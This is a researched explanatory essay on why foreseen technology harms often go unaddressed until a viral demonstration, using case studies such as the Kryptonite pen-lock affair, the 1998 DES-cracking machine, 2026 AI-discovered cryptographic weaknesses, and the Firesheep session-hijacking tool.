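# Why foreseen technology harms often wait for a viral demonstration before anyone acts

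## Why a warning alone often changes little

Engineers, scientists and security researchers often describe a technological harm years before anyone prevents it. In several well-known cases, the responsible firm or government acted only after many people had watched someone cause the harm or had suffered it themselves. Political scientists, psychologists and economists have studied parts of this delay, mostly in work on natural disasters. People worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have also taken an interest in it, because some of them doubt that an unmistakable public sign of danger will come in time.

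Bicycle locks are a small example. In 1992 a British cycling magazine described how the barrel of a cheap ballpoint pen could open the tubular cylinder locks then common on bicycles, and BBC radio questioned trade executives about it that December. The story then dropped from view, according to BikeBiz's *What does Kryptonite Corp think about blogging*, an interview with a manager at the American lockmaker Kryptonite. On Sunday 12 September 2004 a San Francisco cyclist, Chris Brennan, wrote on an internet forum that he had opened his own lock with a pen, and other cyclists soon posted videos. *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Lock* (Polgreen, 2004) reported that 125,000 people had downloaded one of the videos by Thursday. Kryptonite promised a limited upgrade that day, and on 23 September, eleven days after Brennan's post, it offered to exchange the locks for free.

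A foreseen harm, such as theft by pen, is one that named people described in public, or to those responsible, before it was widespread. A warning is a statement that a harm is possible or likely, without showing it. A demonstration shows that the harm can be done, whether it comes from researchers, protesters or real misuse, and a viral demonstration is one that spreads far beyond specialists within days. Action means a fix by the responsible firm, a binding rule or the enforcement of one. Hearings and statements are counted separately because they bind nobody. The lag is the time from the first clear warning to the first action. For the pen trick, it was about twelve years, and the clips circulated only in the last eleven days.

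The clips explain only part of Kryptonite's response. The company's manager told BikeBiz that a lock with a different mechanism was already close to launch, and that the forum post "made us do things quicker". Kryptonite had changed hands since 1992, and he said its management had never heard of the old articles. The firm also had money at stake, because it promised owners up to $3,500 if a thief broke the lock and took the bicycle. *Bike Lock Fiasco* (2004), a post on the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker, identified the spread of the knowledge as the trigger, since lock-picking hobbyists had apparently known the trick for some time. Master Lock, a competitor that sold some locks of the same type but was not the focus of the clips, did not announce a recall until 1 October. Several explanations of the delay fit these facts, and they lead to different expectations about other cases.

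### Scarce attention and vivid examples

Governments can attend to only a few problems at once. The political scientist John Kingdon built a theory on this in 1984, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues summarise in *During Disaster* (2021). The theory describes three parallel streams: problems that compete for attention, solutions that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning who governs, what interest groups want and how officials read the public mood. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. A warning enters only the problem stream, and Kingdon thought that statistics and programme reviews often fail to draw attention to a problem without a push.

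A sudden, harmful and widely noticed event, known as a focusing event, can push a problem onto the policy agenda. Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly in 1997. Under his definition, the event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals possible future harm, the harm falls on a definable place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same moment. A staged demonstration without victims can meet this definition because it can reveal a possible future harm. An expert report usually cannot, because specialists and officials may read it years before the public hears of it, if the public ever does.

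Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will focus attention. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States draw attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on issues with this much conflict, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. They also cite research in which repeated experience created opportunities for policy change but single events rarely did. Even a new law is weak evidence that anyone learned from an event, since many such laws only increase funding for existing programmes.

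To explain the years of inaction before an event, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) points to what Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called policy monopolies, stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it. Under such an arrangement, policy can stay unchanged for a long time, however many warnings come from outside.

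On this account, action should follow a demonstration quickly or not at all, and mainly where a fix is at hand. Kryptonite had its new lock almost ready. AI policy before 2021 looks like the opposite case. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's streams to 63 strategy documents that the US federal government had gathered from 2016 to 2020. The events and statistics in them were overwhelmingly economic or geopolitical, with minimal attention to events involving social or ethical harm. Broad statements about ethics often led to no specific proposal. Schiff tentatively attributes this to a shortage of available solutions that were both technically feasible and acceptable to those in power.

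In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked people whether the letter K appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most chose first because words that begin with K are easier to recall, but K is more often third. A new technology has caused few accidents that people can recall, so the harm a warning describes can seem unlikely.

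In January 2005 experts called the levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, as Healy and Malhotra recount in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). In 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control with 64% of the vote, including majorities in counties that most of the money would never reach. Katrina had provided hardly any new information about California's levees, but it had shown what could happen when levees fail.

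The effect can also wear off. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding; by mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, so the true fall was probably smaller, but concern very likely did fall. If availability drives action, one-off fixes should outlast the memory of a demonstration, while protections that need money or enforcement every year should weaken as that memory fades. Real events mix vividness with new information, so psychologists have also studied vividness in the laboratory.

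### Who pays, and what voters reward

Often the people who could pay for a fix do not bear the harm. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews explains that buyers and sellers may ignore costs that fall on third parties. Courts typically want evidence of harm before they grant relief, and legislators and regulators often want the same before they act. A firm can therefore believe a warning and still find it cheaper to do nothing. A viral demonstration makes doing nothing more expensive for such a firm. Kryptonite faced class-action lawsuits within two weeks of the forum post, and later put the overall cost of the affair at about $10 million. Firms that are sheltered from lost sales, lawsuits and regulators can probably ignore a demonstration.

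Elected governments have incentives of their own, and here there are numbers. Healy and Malhotra combined three kinds of records for American counties: presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, federal spending by programme, and the damage from natural disasters. They sorted the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning, and added up each for the three years before an election. Then they estimated an equation of this form:

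*incumbent party's vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × its previous vote share + error*

Damage and spending enter the model as logarithms of dollars per person. The county effect controls for permanent differences between counties, and the year effect controls for anything that moved the whole country in that election. The estimates then show whether a county voted differently than it usually does when it had more damage or received more spending than usual.

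When a county's disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had an estimated effect on the vote close to zero in every version of the equation. Federal budgets also favored relief over preparedness, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness from 1985 to 2004, while disasters did $16.5 billion of damage a year.

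Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness by relating the damage in each county to preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in that spending, or $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the reduction was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 saved per dollar spent within a single cycle. Projects such as levees keep working in later cycles, which raises the total to about $15 per dollar, assuming a 4% interest rate and 6% yearly depreciation. These figures are averages over past projects. If governments build the most urgent projects first, the next dollar would save somewhat less.

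The claim that voters reward relief and ignore prevention slightly overstates the evidence. When Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from collective relief such as debris removal, only the payments to individuals won votes. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so part of the difference in how voters respond to relief and prevention may reflect a preference for direct payments over public works.

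Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion more directly. In 2021 they asked 2,932 American adults whether government should put spending on disaster prevention or relief first. Prevention led by 69% to 20%, and it stayed ahead after respondents had read arguments for relief. Respondents didn't have to act on their stated preferences, and the sample was not random, but Gilens and colleagues also found that in real elections, ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

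The two findings can both be true. Voters may want prevention but fail to reward it, because relief cheques arrive while a disaster is in the news and a sound levee gets no coverage. Gilens and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite evidence that state legislators underestimate how much their constituents care about prevention. A demonstration might then matter less because it changes what people want than because it makes prevention visible, so that politicians can claim credit for it.

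### Waiting for others to be alarmed

A person may believe a warning, care about it, and still not act because nobody else is acting. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, draws on an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, while a student beside two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and everyone takes the others' calm as a sign that there is no emergency.

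A fire alarm gets people to leave a building, although it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. It creates common knowledge: everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. Yudkowsky argues that there will never be such an alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the general reasoning ability of people. He expects signs of it to remain open to dispute until very late, because experts can always explain an achievement away as narrower or easier than it looked. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that people had named chess, Go, conversation and driving as signs that general AI was near, and that machines have since managed all of them without any broad agreement on what this means. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) from MIRI, the AI safety institute where Yudkowsky works, quoted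 his view that the choice is to act without the alarm or to act too late.

Results from a few minutes in a smoky room may not carry over to years of public policy. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to. If so, a profession could agree on a threshold in advance and practise its response. Students who were alone in the room also acted without an alarm in three cases out of four. By analogy, a single firm with clear responsibility should often act on a private warning, and the waiting should be worst where responsibility is spread across an industry or among many states.

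The pen trick passed the test that Yudkowsky expects AI to fail. A Brooklyn designer who had read the rumours went home and opened his $90 lock with a pen within thirty seconds. Anyone with the same lock could repeat this, so Kryptonite had nothing to dispute. Demonstrations that viewers can check should bring faster action than those an expert must interpret, even if both draw the same audience.

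### The case for waiting

Delay is sometimes good judgement, because many warnings prove false, or true only in a general way. In 2005 and 2006 a strain of bird flu raised worldwide concern about a pandemic, but it did not cause one in the years that followed. Experts had long expected a pandemic of some sort, but Covid-19 was caused by a different virus. Andrews would like societies to anticipate more, but grants that tools which react to evidence are practical and less likely to waste resources on insignificant concerns.

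Suppose a fix costs 10, the harm would cost 30, and one in five warnings of this kind is true. The expected harm is 0.2 × 30 = 6, less than the cost of the fix, so it is reasonable to wait. If a demonstration then raises the probability to 0.9, the expected harm becomes 27 and the fix is worth making. The people who waited were not careless or short-sighted, because the demonstration gave them information that the warning lacked. In general, the fix is worth making when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of the fix divided by the cost of the harm, which here is one third. If the harm would cost 100 instead, the threshold falls to one tenth, and the warning alone is enough reason to act because the expected harm is already 20.

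This holds when the choice is between acting now and never acting. An official who could count on a demonstration before the harm would do better to wait, even if the harm would cost 100, because the fix would be needed only one time in five, at an average cost of 2. With these numbers, waiting beats acting at once only if the first convincing demonstration comes before the harm, rather than being the harm itself, in more than five cases out of nine.

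A firm may also fail to act because of bad incentives rather than doubt. Using the same figures, a firm that would bear only a tenth of a harm of 100 expects to lose 2 after the warning and 9 after the demonstration. Both are less than the 10 it would cost to act, so it does nothing either way. More evidence will not change its decision, however convincing, but lawsuits or lost customers might.

In the lock case, anyone who had read the 1992 article could check its claim with a pen, so doubt about the facts cannot explain much of the twelve-year delay, at least among those readers. The size of the harm might explain more. Even after half a million people had learned the trick from the clips, the Kryptonite manager told BikeBiz that theft claims mentioning a pen had risen but had made no "huge leap". He had an interest in saying so. If he was right, leaving the old locks on sale had done cyclists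 less harm than the uproar suggested.

### Choosing cases that include failures

Lists of famous demonstrations tend to contain successful ones, because their success made them famous. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists twelve cases from the history of other technologies, including the Chernobyl reactor fire, the discovery of the ozone hole and the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which doctors left hundreds of black men untreated for decades. For ten of the twelve, it records tighter rules, a new institution or a change in public opinion afterwards. The exceptions are extreme weather, whose effect on climate policy is unclear, and the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. The list is useful as a set of examples, which is all it is meant to be, but ten in twelve is not a reliable success rate, because warnings that led to change are more likely to be remembered and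 listed.

Looking only at cases where action followed a viral demonstration can make demonstrations seem effective when they are not. Suppose there are 200 foreseen harms, half of them get a viral demonstration, and people act on ten harms in each half. The demonstrations made no difference, because people acted on 10% of the harms either way. But someone who looked only for demonstrations followed by action would find ten examples and no counterexamples.

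Even when action does follow an event, the event can get too much credit. AI Impacts notes in its entry on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident that American safety rules were already tightening and utilities had already cancelled many planned reactors. Some events also lead to action on the wrong target. Opposition to genetically modified crops rose by double digits in many European countries after mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which had much to do with crops.

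The remedy is to study failures alongside successes, as Birkland does in *After Disaster* for earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The cases that follow, from code-breaking to weapons talks, include demonstrations that drew large audiences and changed little, and one weapon, the blinding laser, that states banned without a viral demonstration. Each case covers who foresaw the harm and when, what people saw, who acted and how soon, what else could have caused the action, and whether the fix lasted. Eight cases or pairs of cases cannot show how often demonstrations lead to action, but they can count against an explanation, for instance if a firm that bore none of the harm acted on a private warning, or if a display that everyone could repeat at home led nobody to act. They are a poor test of the argument for waiting, because false warnings that everyone ignored rarely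 leave a history to study.

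## Breaking ciphers: the DES machine of 1998 and the undisclosed attacks of 2026

A cipher scrambles messages using a key, a secret number that also lets whoever holds it unscramble them. Like a combination lock, a cipher can be opened by anyone with enough time to try every possibility. In January 1977 the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS) adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed, to protect the government's unclassified data, and banks adopted it too. A DES key has 56 binary digits, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys to try, about 72 quadrillion, and each extra digit would double that number. An eavesdropper with fast enough hardware can try each key on an intercepted message until readable text comes out, without any insight into the cipher.

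Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, thought a key of 56 binary digits was too short. In *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977), they described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would try all 2⁵⁶ keys in about 20 hours and find the right one in half that time on average. They estimated that it would cost $20 million, or about $5,000 per key found over five years of use, and expected the price to fall quickly. Only an intelligence agency was likely to pay that much in 1977, but organisations keep using ciphers for decades, and some of the data they encrypt must stay secret for decades more.

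The NBS had heard the argument before the paper appeared. At a workshop it held in August 1976, participants thought such a machine was unlikely before 1990 and would cost tens of millions of dollars. Sceptics also doubted that a million chips would run for long without a breakdown. Their doubts about the engineering were reasonable, and in 1981 Diffie raised his estimate to $50 million and a two-day search.

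The National Security Agency (NSA), which advised the government on the strength of DES, had a reason to prefer a weaker cipher because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, but cleared the agency of tampering with the design. An internal NSA history, declassified much later, records that the agency had wanted a key of only 48 bits.

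The government renewed the standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993. That year Michael Wiener, a Canadian cryptographer, published a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average, but still nobody publicly built one.

### A machine to settle the argument

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, built a machine to break the DES cipher in 1998 for less than $250,000. It had more than 1,500 custom chips, each testing 60 million keys a second, for a total of about 90 billion. On 13 July, RSA Data Security opened a contest to decrypt a message, and the EFF's machine found the key in 56 hours.

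*time to try every key = 2⁵⁶ ÷ 90 billion per second ≈ 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days*

*keys tried in 56 hours = 201,600 seconds × 90 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁶, or 25% of all keys*

An average search would have taken about 4.6 days, so the EFF had some luck. The machine was about eleven times slower than the one Diffie and Hellman had described and about eighty times cheaper. Anyone could check the result by decrypting the contest message with the announced key. The EFF also published the circuit designs and software in a book, *Cracking DES* (1998), so others could build their own machines.

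Lengthening the key defeats this kind of machine completely. At the same speed, a search through all 128-digit keys would take about 10²⁰ years.

The effort to replace DES began before the machine appeared, so the machine can't have prompted it. When the NBS, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), renewed DES in 1993, it said it would consider stronger alternatives at the next review. It announced its search for a successor in January 1997 and that September called for designs with keys of at least 128 bits. Submissions closed in June 1998, a month before the contest. NIST picked a winner in October 2000 and issued the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001, a pace that suggests little alarm.

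The machine had a clearer effect on people who were still using DES. In January 1999 NIST proposed revising the old standard, citing the recent hardware attack as the reason it could no longer support ordinary DES for many applications. The final version, issued that October, allowed ordinary DES only in older systems and made triple DES, which applies the cipher three times, the preferred method. This rule was binding on federal agencies and came fifteen months after the demonstration and twenty-two years after the paper. The remedy was already available, since triple DES had been around for years.

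The demonstration also made it harder for American officials to argue that DES was strong. Volunteers had already found a DES key in June 1997 by linking thousands of computers over the internet, but officials cited the effort involved as evidence of DES's strength. Robert Litt of the Justice Department pointed out in 1998 that it had taken 14,000 Pentium computers four months to decrypt one message. The EFF's single machine took under three days. Two months later the White House relaxed its export controls on 56-bit encryption, but software companies had lobbied for that for years, and the timing alone cannot show that the EFF had a part in it.

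The fix has lasted, and NIST still relies on AES. It withdrew DES in 2005 and stopped approving triple DES for new encryption after 2023. It is harder to say whether the delay did much damage. No well-known theft from those two decades used a DES key search, but an intelligence agency that read other people's messages this way would not have announced it.

### Weaknesses announced without details

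In December 2026 the order of events was nearly the reverse. Officials and companies confirmed that a danger existed, and nobody showed it.

The danger is to public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret without having shared one beforehand. Each user has a private key and a public key calculated from it, and security depends on how hard it is to work out the private key from the public one. The two common systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on different mathematical problems. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could break both. No such computer exists yet, but NIST began a search for replacements in 2016 and issued the first post-quantum standards in 2024.

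So a proof on paper had already led to a good deal of action. About 70% of British internet traffic had post-quantum protection by December 2026, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). The rest was moving slowly. Under an American timetable from October, described in EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the last of the old systems could still stay in use for another nine years.

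On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its advisory said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use and added to a "significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). On the same day the NSA and two other US cyber offices said that AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the faster move. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

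Three days later the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not affect the post-quantum standards.

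Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had confirmed part of this to journalists on 3 December. He said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, which he would not identify. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin reports that Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

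Many readers confused this undisclosed attack on today's systems with a theoretical one that Anthropic had published on 30 November. The published attack would require a quantum computer and targets structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards meant to replace those systems. Anthropic had shown the results to the government and a panel of outside cryptographers before publishing them. NIST (2026) assessed the reported results and remained confident in its standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that some security experts objected that the announcement was more alarming than its practical effect justified.

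Outsiders tried to work out the secret from the official advice. The NSA had told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, but suggested that large RSA keys might do as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred from this that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would not be a serious threat without a big advance in building quantum computers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken. Both accounts fit the advice, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed them.

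Cryptographers can call a system "broken" before anyone is able to carry out the attack, which makes the official reassurance less odd than it sounds. The best published attack for ordinary computers on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If someone found a method that took 2¹⁰⁰, cryptographers would call the curve broken, because the new method would be 268 million times faster. Yet at 90 billion steps a second, the speed of the EFF's machine, it would still take about 450 billion years. Outsiders don't know how many steps the undisclosed attack takes, and the number might be far lower. Attacks also tend to improve, so a discovery can justify an urgent replacement years before anyone can use it to read a message.

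### Which dates moved

The firms that had made the discoveries changed their plans most. Government deadlines hardly moved in the first week.

| Systems | Plan before December | Change by 7 December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own | Several years out | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| US federal agencies | Key exchange by 2030 and signatures by 2031 for the most important systems; everything by 2035 | NIST promised a faster timetable but gave no dates |
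| US national security systems | A milestone on 1 January 2027 | NSA urged operators to speed up immediately |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | None |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) shows that the January milestone predated the warning. President Trump had already set the 2030 and 2031 deadlines in an executive order in June. The NCSC asked organisations to act urgently but to follow their existing timetable. Whitehouse complained that some organisations had treated that timetable as optional.

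Browser makers were quicker. On 4 December Google and Mozilla said they were dropping a widely used elliptic-curve standard, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). If they finish, this will count as a fix by the responsible firms, whereas most of the other changes were only advice or promises.

### Official confirmation instead of a public display

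For the organisations that run the internet's cryptography, advice from trusted bodies seems to have largely taken the place of a demonstration. Two browser makers changed course within two days of an advisory that named no broken algorithm and showed no attack. But some of these organisations knew more than the public did. Google was doing its own AI research on cryptography, and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had received a briefing. The speed at which banks and hospitals move would be a better test, if they have only the official advice. Even then, others would already have prepared the way for them, much as NIST could point DES users to an existing substitute in 1999.

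The public could neither verify the warning nor judge how serious it was. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes online rumours that RSA had been completely broken or that banks were days from exposure. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, plunged. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that by the weekend a US official was assuring them that people did not need to hoard food. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they also advised businesses to move quickly. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade without the years of testing that preceded the year 2000, and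 that important systems will fail during it.

The many confirmations were also not fully independent. Britain got its information from the United States, and two of the eight companies behind the joint endorsement had made the discoveries. Two rival laboratories found weaknesses separately, which is stronger evidence, although they coordinated their account with the government. The NSA also has an old conflict of interest, because it reads foreign messages. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet, which outsiders cannot determine. But the conflict arguably makes its advice to upgrade more believable, since it gives something up when it tells everyone to abandon a cipher it might be able to break. In the 1970s, by contrast, the NSA's advice favoured a short key, which suited its interests.

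A demonstration need not reveal the method. Someone who can recover private keys could publish the answer to a challenge set by others, as the EFF did, and let everyone verify it. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, makes a related point about HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview helped to attack in July. Outsiders could run that attack on a weaker version of HAWK and see that it recovered keys. An attack is harder to verify if it only speeds up a calculation that would still take far too long to finish. A computer can check a proof of the speed-up, but experts still have to make sure that it proves the right thing.

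If the December weaknesses are of this slower kind, there may be nothing for the public to watch. Even a small-scale attack would show rival codebreakers which algorithm is weak. A zero-knowledge proof can sometimes convince others that a claim is true without revealing why, but the joint statement did not include one.

The government may soon restrict who can check such claims, which would leave fewer people outside it able to judge whether the next warning is true. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report of 6 December, cites two unnamed sources who said that the NSA wants a first look at significant AI findings in code-breaking and may require security clearances for sensitive work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October by one source's account. If Anthropic's discovery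 prompted its pause, the government knew at least a month before it warned the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that these decisions belonged to the government. The joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic was less supportive, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. One of the sources told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

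## Stolen logins on open Wi-Fi: Firesheep, 2010

Websites have been able to encrypt their traffic since the mid-1990s, when the browser maker Netscape invented SSL. But in 2010, most large sites still used it only to protect the password at login.

After a site checks a user's password, it sends the browser a short piece of text called a session cookie. The browser returns the cookie with every later request, so the user does not have to log in again for each page. Anyone who copies the cookie can use the account without knowing the password.

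On an open Wi-Fi network, the radio signal from one laptop reaches every other computer in the room. A computer normally ignores traffic meant for others, but free software can make many of them record it. If a site encrypted only its login page, the recording contained the cookie in readable form. Users could do little about this. *Firesheep, a day later*, a post by Eric Butler and the security consultant Ian Gallagher, explains that logging out of Twitter, Amazon or Yahoo deleted the cookie from the browser but left stolen copies working. Just opening a news page with a Facebook "Like" button made the browser send its Facebook cookie again.

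The known remedy was to encrypt the whole session with HTTPS so that an eavesdropper could not read the cookie. The site also had to mark the cookie as secure, or the browser might send it over an unencrypted connection. A Wi-Fi password was a poor substitute, since anyone else who had it could intercept the traffic with one more step.

### Tools for specialists, 2007 to 2009

Gallagher and Butler, a web developer in Seattle, traced tools and papers on the problem back to at least 2004. They named three earlier releases that had drawn some press, and wrote that very little changed after each.

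Robert Graham of Errata Security released the first, the programs Ferret and Hamster, in August 2007. Ferret recorded traffic and Hamster reused the cookies in it. Graham demonstrated the attack on live sessions in a conference room and took control of a Gmail account, according to TidBITS's *Sidejack Attack Jimmies Open Gmail, Other Services*. He did not warn the sites privately, because Gmail, the most affected site, already offered HTTPS to anyone who typed the secure address. That September, Giobbi and Reges (2007) published an official warning through CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that tracks software flaws.

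Mike Perry had described a related weakness in 2007, but Graham's tools overshadowed it. An attacker could steal cookies even from a site that encrypted everything, if the site had not marked them as secure. The attacker could insert an unencrypted image from that site into another page, and the victim's browser would send the cookie with its request for the image. Perry (2008), in *365-Day*, a conference talk, said most major sites had still not fixed this after a year, and promised to publish a program that automated the theft. The Register's *CookieMonster nabs user creds from secure sites* (2008) reported that about 225 security professionals had the program, Cookie Monster, by September 2008. Perry said in iTnews' *Question time with reverse engineer, Mike Perry* that only Google, Microsoft, Twitter and LinkedIn had answered him. LinkedIn gave several indications that it would not encrypt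 private messages, on the grounds that this was "an attack against the end-user, not the web application itself".

That summer, sixteen days before Perry's talk, Google did give Gmail users a setting that kept the whole session encrypted. A commenter on Slashdot's *A Good Reason To Go Full-Time SSL For Gmail* (2008) said Google did so only after learning of the talk. That is plausible, but *Making security easier* (Rideout, 2008), the Gmail post that announced the setting, does not mention Perry. It says Gmail left the choice to users because encryption could slow their mail.

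In May 2009 Azim Poonawala released FBController, a tool that took over Facebook accounts using cookies its user had to obtain by other means. A Facebook spokesman said the company knew of the tool and could still detect suspicious behaviour, according to CNET News' *FBController allows for hijacking of Facebook accounts* (2009). Facebook kept sending its cookies unencrypted.

### Names and photographs in a sidebar

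Butler and Gallagher presented Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser, at a San Diego hacker conference on 24 October 2010. A user opened a sidebar, clicked "Start Capturing" and waited. When someone on the same network visited a site the add-on covered, their name and photograph appeared in the sidebar. Butler wrote in *Firesheep*, "Double-click on someone, and you're instantly logged in as them."

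People downloaded the add-on more than 129,000 times in just over a day. The count was nearly 550,000 after a little more than a week, according to IT World Canada's *Firesheep not evil, says snooping tool’s maker*. Butler and Gallagher (2010) put it at 919,997 in their 9 December talk, *Firesheep*.

Firesheep exploited the same flaw that Hamster had exploited three years earlier. Hamster had press coverage too. SensePost's *mh.blackhatFeedback(Side-jacking, Hamster)* suggests, with some doubt, that the 2007 story reached the BBC and CNN. But Firesheep took less skill to use. Graham had called his own tools "point-and-click easy" in Errata Security's *SideJacking with Hamster* (2007), but commenters on that post could not start Hamster on Windows Vista, had the wrong network card or saw only their own traffic. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Fleeced by Firesheep?* credits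 Firesheep's ease of use, and the publicity that came with it, for the new attention to an old problem.

Victims could also recognise themselves. Most people wouldn't understand a list of intercepted cookies, but anyone would understand seeing their own face on a stranger's screen or, worse, a classmate's. The Harvard Crimson (2010) observed that a snoop in a coffee shop could only spy on strangers, and that the add-on was far more devastating in lecture rooms and libraries where everyone knew each other.

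Firesheep did not work for everyone. The security journalist Brian Krebs (2010) tried it on three computers and captured only his own logins, apparently because some network cards do not pass on other people's traffic. Many others who downloaded the add-on must have had the same result. But one reader replied to Krebs from a Starbucks that he had access to six Facebook accounts and somebody's Hotmail. Perhaps it was enough to prompt action that everyone knew anyone in the room might succeed.

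This comparison is suggestive, but other conditions also changed between 2007 and 2010. Facebook had far more users by 2010, so the same tool would have had more victims and more people reading about it. Encryption had also become cheaper.

### From option to default

Facebook was the first large social network to react. By 9 November, sixteen days after the release, it had announced plans to encrypt whole sessions, as The Register's *Firesheep developer poohpoohs mitigation tools* (2010) reported. It began offering this as an option on 26 January 2011.

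A month later, on 27 February, Senator Charles Schumer of New York held a press event in a Manhattan coffee shop and called on large sites to switch to HTTPS. Two of his staff showed reporters how to hijack an account, according to Softpedia's *U.S. Senator Urges Internet Giants to Implement Default HTTPS*. Fox Business' *Sen. Schumer Calls for Increased Public WiFi Security* reported that Schumer named Firesheep and said the flaw had been well recognised since at least 2007. His letter to Amazon, Facebook, Twitter, Yahoo and eight other companies was not binding. Twitter added an HTTPS option in March.

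| Site | Setting to encrypt the whole session | Encryption by default | Default relative to Firesheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | July 2008 | January 2010 | Nine months before |
| Twitter | March 2011 | February 2012 | Almost 16 months after |
| Facebook | January 2011 | November 2012 to July 2013 | About 25 to 33 months after |

Making encryption optional was only a partial fix. Only about 35% of Facebook's users had turned it on by the time the company began switching everyone over, two years after Firesheep. Privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian argued that companies know users rarely change such settings. Even users who turned encryption on were not fully protected, because Facebook dropped back to an unencrypted connection for many apps (eWeek, *Twitter Enables HTTPS for All Users*, 2012).

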